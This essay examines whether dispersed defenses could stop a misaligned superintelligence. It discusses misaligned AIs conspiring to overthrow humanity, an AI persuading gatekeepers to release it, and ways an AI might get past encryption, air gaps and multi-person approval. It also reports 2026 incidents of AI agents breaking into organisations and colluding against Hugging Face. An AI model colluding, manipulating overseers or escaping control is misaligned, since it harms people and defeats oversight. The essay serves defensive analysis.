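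Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, doubts that people build defenses before they need them, though he commented before reading Buterin's essay. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the first cases appeared. He adds that even after Covid, governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

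The record since then is mixed. Most buildings still lack good filters, and Australia's advice on running a utility in isolation is not binding. But Ethereum's developers diversified their software years before a bug made it necessary. They expected attacks, and they didn't have to wait for a government or millions of building owners to act.

### Would rival AIs defend people?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks even thousands of leading AI companies might not provide independent defenders. The companies would all use similar methods and data, and one AI can pick up another's behavior if its training data includes the other's output.

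Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If half of each company's risk comes from a shared training method, the chance rises to about 15%, by the earlier calculation for shared flaws. Adding a sixth company that uses the same method would hardly lower that chance.

Finnveden adds that several misaligned AIs could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why they wouldn't cooperate with people instead. Any of them could expose the others in return for a reward. People can also offer contracts backed by courts, whereas AIs planning to break the law have less reason to trust each other's promises. An AI that gained little from extra resources might accept a modest payment.

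Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answers that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that any tool it gave them for checking its promises could contain a trap. Finnveden favors offering deals but thinks it less than 50% likely that people would make a large enough offer, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson grants that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, but people might not. Bargaining could make it riskier for AIs to join a conspiracy, but it depends on people understanding what the AIs tell them, which becomes harder as the AIs improve.

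Even effective local defenses might not be enough to win a war. Kokotajlo agrees that they could prevent an instant total victory. But he says that even if France's power grid resisted hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Finnveden suggests giving different military units AIs from different companies. Kokotajlo expects governments to reject this because it would slow them down against rivals and they would already trust the leading company's AI.

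### Limits that bind any intelligence

Researchers at RAND have instead looked for things that no intelligence can do. Geist and Moon's 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, sets out a preliminary framework for finding such limits. Gruetzemacher draws on it for his principle that defenders can rely on barriers that an AI can't get around by being clever.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, apply the idea to security engineering as a hypothesis that still needs testing. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defenses. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, adopt encryption meant to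 withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that only the sender and receiver have. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 7 and the next number on the pad is 5. She adds them and keeps the last digit:

(7 + 5) mod 10 = 2

AIvan sees only the 2. If the message was 0, the pad number was 2, and if the message was 1, the pad number was 1. Each of the ten possible messages matches exactly one pad number, and all ten pad numbers were equally likely. However intelligent AIvan is, it can therefore learn nothing about the message from the 2.

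The guarantee holds only if the pad is truly random and as long as the message, and if Alice and Bob exchange it securely beforehand and use it only once. The pad doesn't prevent tampering. Changing the 2 to a 3 would turn Alice's 7 into an 8, so an order to a power station would need a way to prove that nobody had altered it. AIvan could also steal the pad or persuade Bob to reveal the message.

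Ordinary encryption has a weaker basis, since nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for breaking it. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, claims more broadly that the mathematics of computational difficulty sets no practical bounds on AI. Results in that field mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem as the problem grows, while an attacker may need to solve only one case. These results therefore shouldn't be treated as guarantees. But no computer could feasibly try every possible 256-bit key, so an AI would have to find a flaw in the encryption method or bypass it.

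A far more capable AI would also be limited in what it could predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny uncertainties grow until the outcome is unpredictable, and no amount of intelligence can remove them all. If an error doubled every day, measuring a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. An AI planning a worldwide attack therefore could not be certain how it would unfold, which gives some support to Buterin's argument about deterrence.

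But an attacker can often watch what happens and adjust. A comment under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong forum post of the same essay, describes a future AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at 100 times human speed. That is about 125,000 times as much thinking as everyone alive could do. It would have the same limits on prediction as people, but could still easily outplan them.

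*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticizes Vermeer and Heitzenrater's RAND report, mainly because ordinary people have already beaten many of the safeguards the report recommends. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. People can also talk their way past encryption and shielding. Cryptography would not stop a weapon based on new science. The critique still finds the approach attractive, because defenses that worked against a superintelligence would also work against a person misusing one, or against an open model whose safeguards someone had removed.

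Some disconnected systems may be much harder to defeat than the Iranian plant was. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether a superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals. It argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable nuclear weapons before their owners noticed, because governments can cut command systems off from outside networks completely. That would help a country deter another government, but it might not deter an AI with copies in many places and no cities of its own to protect.

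### Persuasion

If technical barriers hold, an AI has to work through the people who can open them. Yudkowsky explored this more than a decade ago in his "AI box" games, in which he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often, though not always, persuaded gatekeepers who knew that their whole job was to refuse. A handful of games can't show how often officials would give in.

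Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion is an unreliable attack that also risks exposure. They recommend requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret among them. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading any one official, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of persuading all three officials it needed. In the other 99.2% of cases, at least one official would refuse and might report the attempt.

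However, the officials may not decide independently. If a quarter of each official's risk comes from a shared cause, such as asking the same compromised AI model for advice, the AI's chance of success rises to about 5%. The AI could also try other groups of officials, or deceive all three with the same false report. Requiring each official to check the facts through a different source would probably help more than adding a fourth who reads the same briefing.

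Buterin's loyal local AI is a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent" analyzer meant to help people resist a stronger persuader. Kokotajlo asks where it would come from. In the scenario, China's leading company has AIs that might compete, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyzer. Gruetzemacher suggests limiting what a persuaded person can do. If governments monitored equipment for engineering microbes, for example, an AI that won over one laboratory worker would still struggle to make a weapon unnoticed.

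### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If one person could cause a catastrophe, spreading control among many people might make it more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines physicists discovering an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. If only one person in 10 million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 800 people today.

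Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have many different motives. Leaving it could require very effective policing and global governance. The constantly recording tag that Buterin criticizes is Bostrom's illustration of how far prevention might have to go. Bostrom also discusses the danger that such powers would make tyranny worse.

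The hypothesis matters for dispersion because having more decision-makers reduces some threats and increases others. If 200 countries each have a 99% chance of preventing a black-ball technology from escaping, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 13%. But if humanity survives when at least one community keeps its defenses working, having more communities improves the chance of survival.

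Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. *AI 2027* illustrates the danger well, since a government that trusted the AI would probably let it run the system. Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is feasible, but notes that societies prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody can armor everyone. For superintelligence, he thinks the world's most powerful AIs have to be well aligned, though weaker ones might safely be less so.

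He doesn't want one company or country to build that AI alone, and he agrees with Buterin that such a plan is worrying. He favors international regulation of AI development, which would be a hegemon only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is. Noah Weinberger, a commenter with a background in political science, replies that the United States and China can each veto the Security Council's resolutions, so he doubts that it could bind them. Both central control and local defense would still require persuading governments that expect to gain from racing ahead.

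### How large a lead, how much time, and whose AI?

Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind the leading AI would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had a trustworthy AI. Davidson thinks a six-month gap is tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. In his 2025 essay, Buterin said that the length of task an AI can complete alone was doubling about every seven months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, an AI six months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long as its rival. If AI research progressed ten times faster, the same lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate, and the leading AI could handle tasks more than 30,000 times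 as long. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far, but this possibility is why people who expect an abrupt acceleration put so little faith in the second-best AI.

Recent gaps look more like the first case. Open models trail closed ones by months, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations in 2026, so neither company seems to have had that ability alone. Hugging Face used a downloaded model in its investigation, which modestly supports Buterin's view that a weaker AI can still be useful in defense. However, the main intruder was an unreleased research model, so comparing public products may understate a company's lead.

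Some defenses take much longer to put in place than others. British government departments can now fix known software weaknesses in about a week, whereas Ukraine has struggled to install small power plants quickly even under bombardment. Slow construction would also delay an AI that needed robot factories, as Davidson suggests. The biological attack that *AI 2027* describes would need much less construction, so slow installation of filters would hurt defenders most in that scenario.

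The obvious response is to prepare early. In the RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that participants considered it crucial to build resilience before the crisis and gave priority to stronger infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise advise the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of relying entirely on winning the AI race or slowing it. They are mainly concerned with rival states, but preparing without predicting how AI will develop makes equal sense against a rogue AI.

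The 2026 evidence on independence is the least encouraging for dispersed defense. Ron and colleagues' coding experiment found shared errors, and METR found that small rogue deployments were possible at four leading companies. Both findings suggest that rivals can produce AIs with similar faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face together all came from OpenAI, so the attack doesn't show that competitors' AIs would conspire, and many other agents didn't join. But OpenAI was slow to recognize that its own agents were responsible, so it couldn't count on the agents that stayed out to raise an effective alarm.

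Developers could have one company's model sabotage a piece of work and see whether another company's model reports it. Until such tests give good results, it would be safer to include defenses that people can check without trusting any AI. For example, a technician can measure how many particles get through an air filter, and a crew can close a valve by hand and see the water stop.
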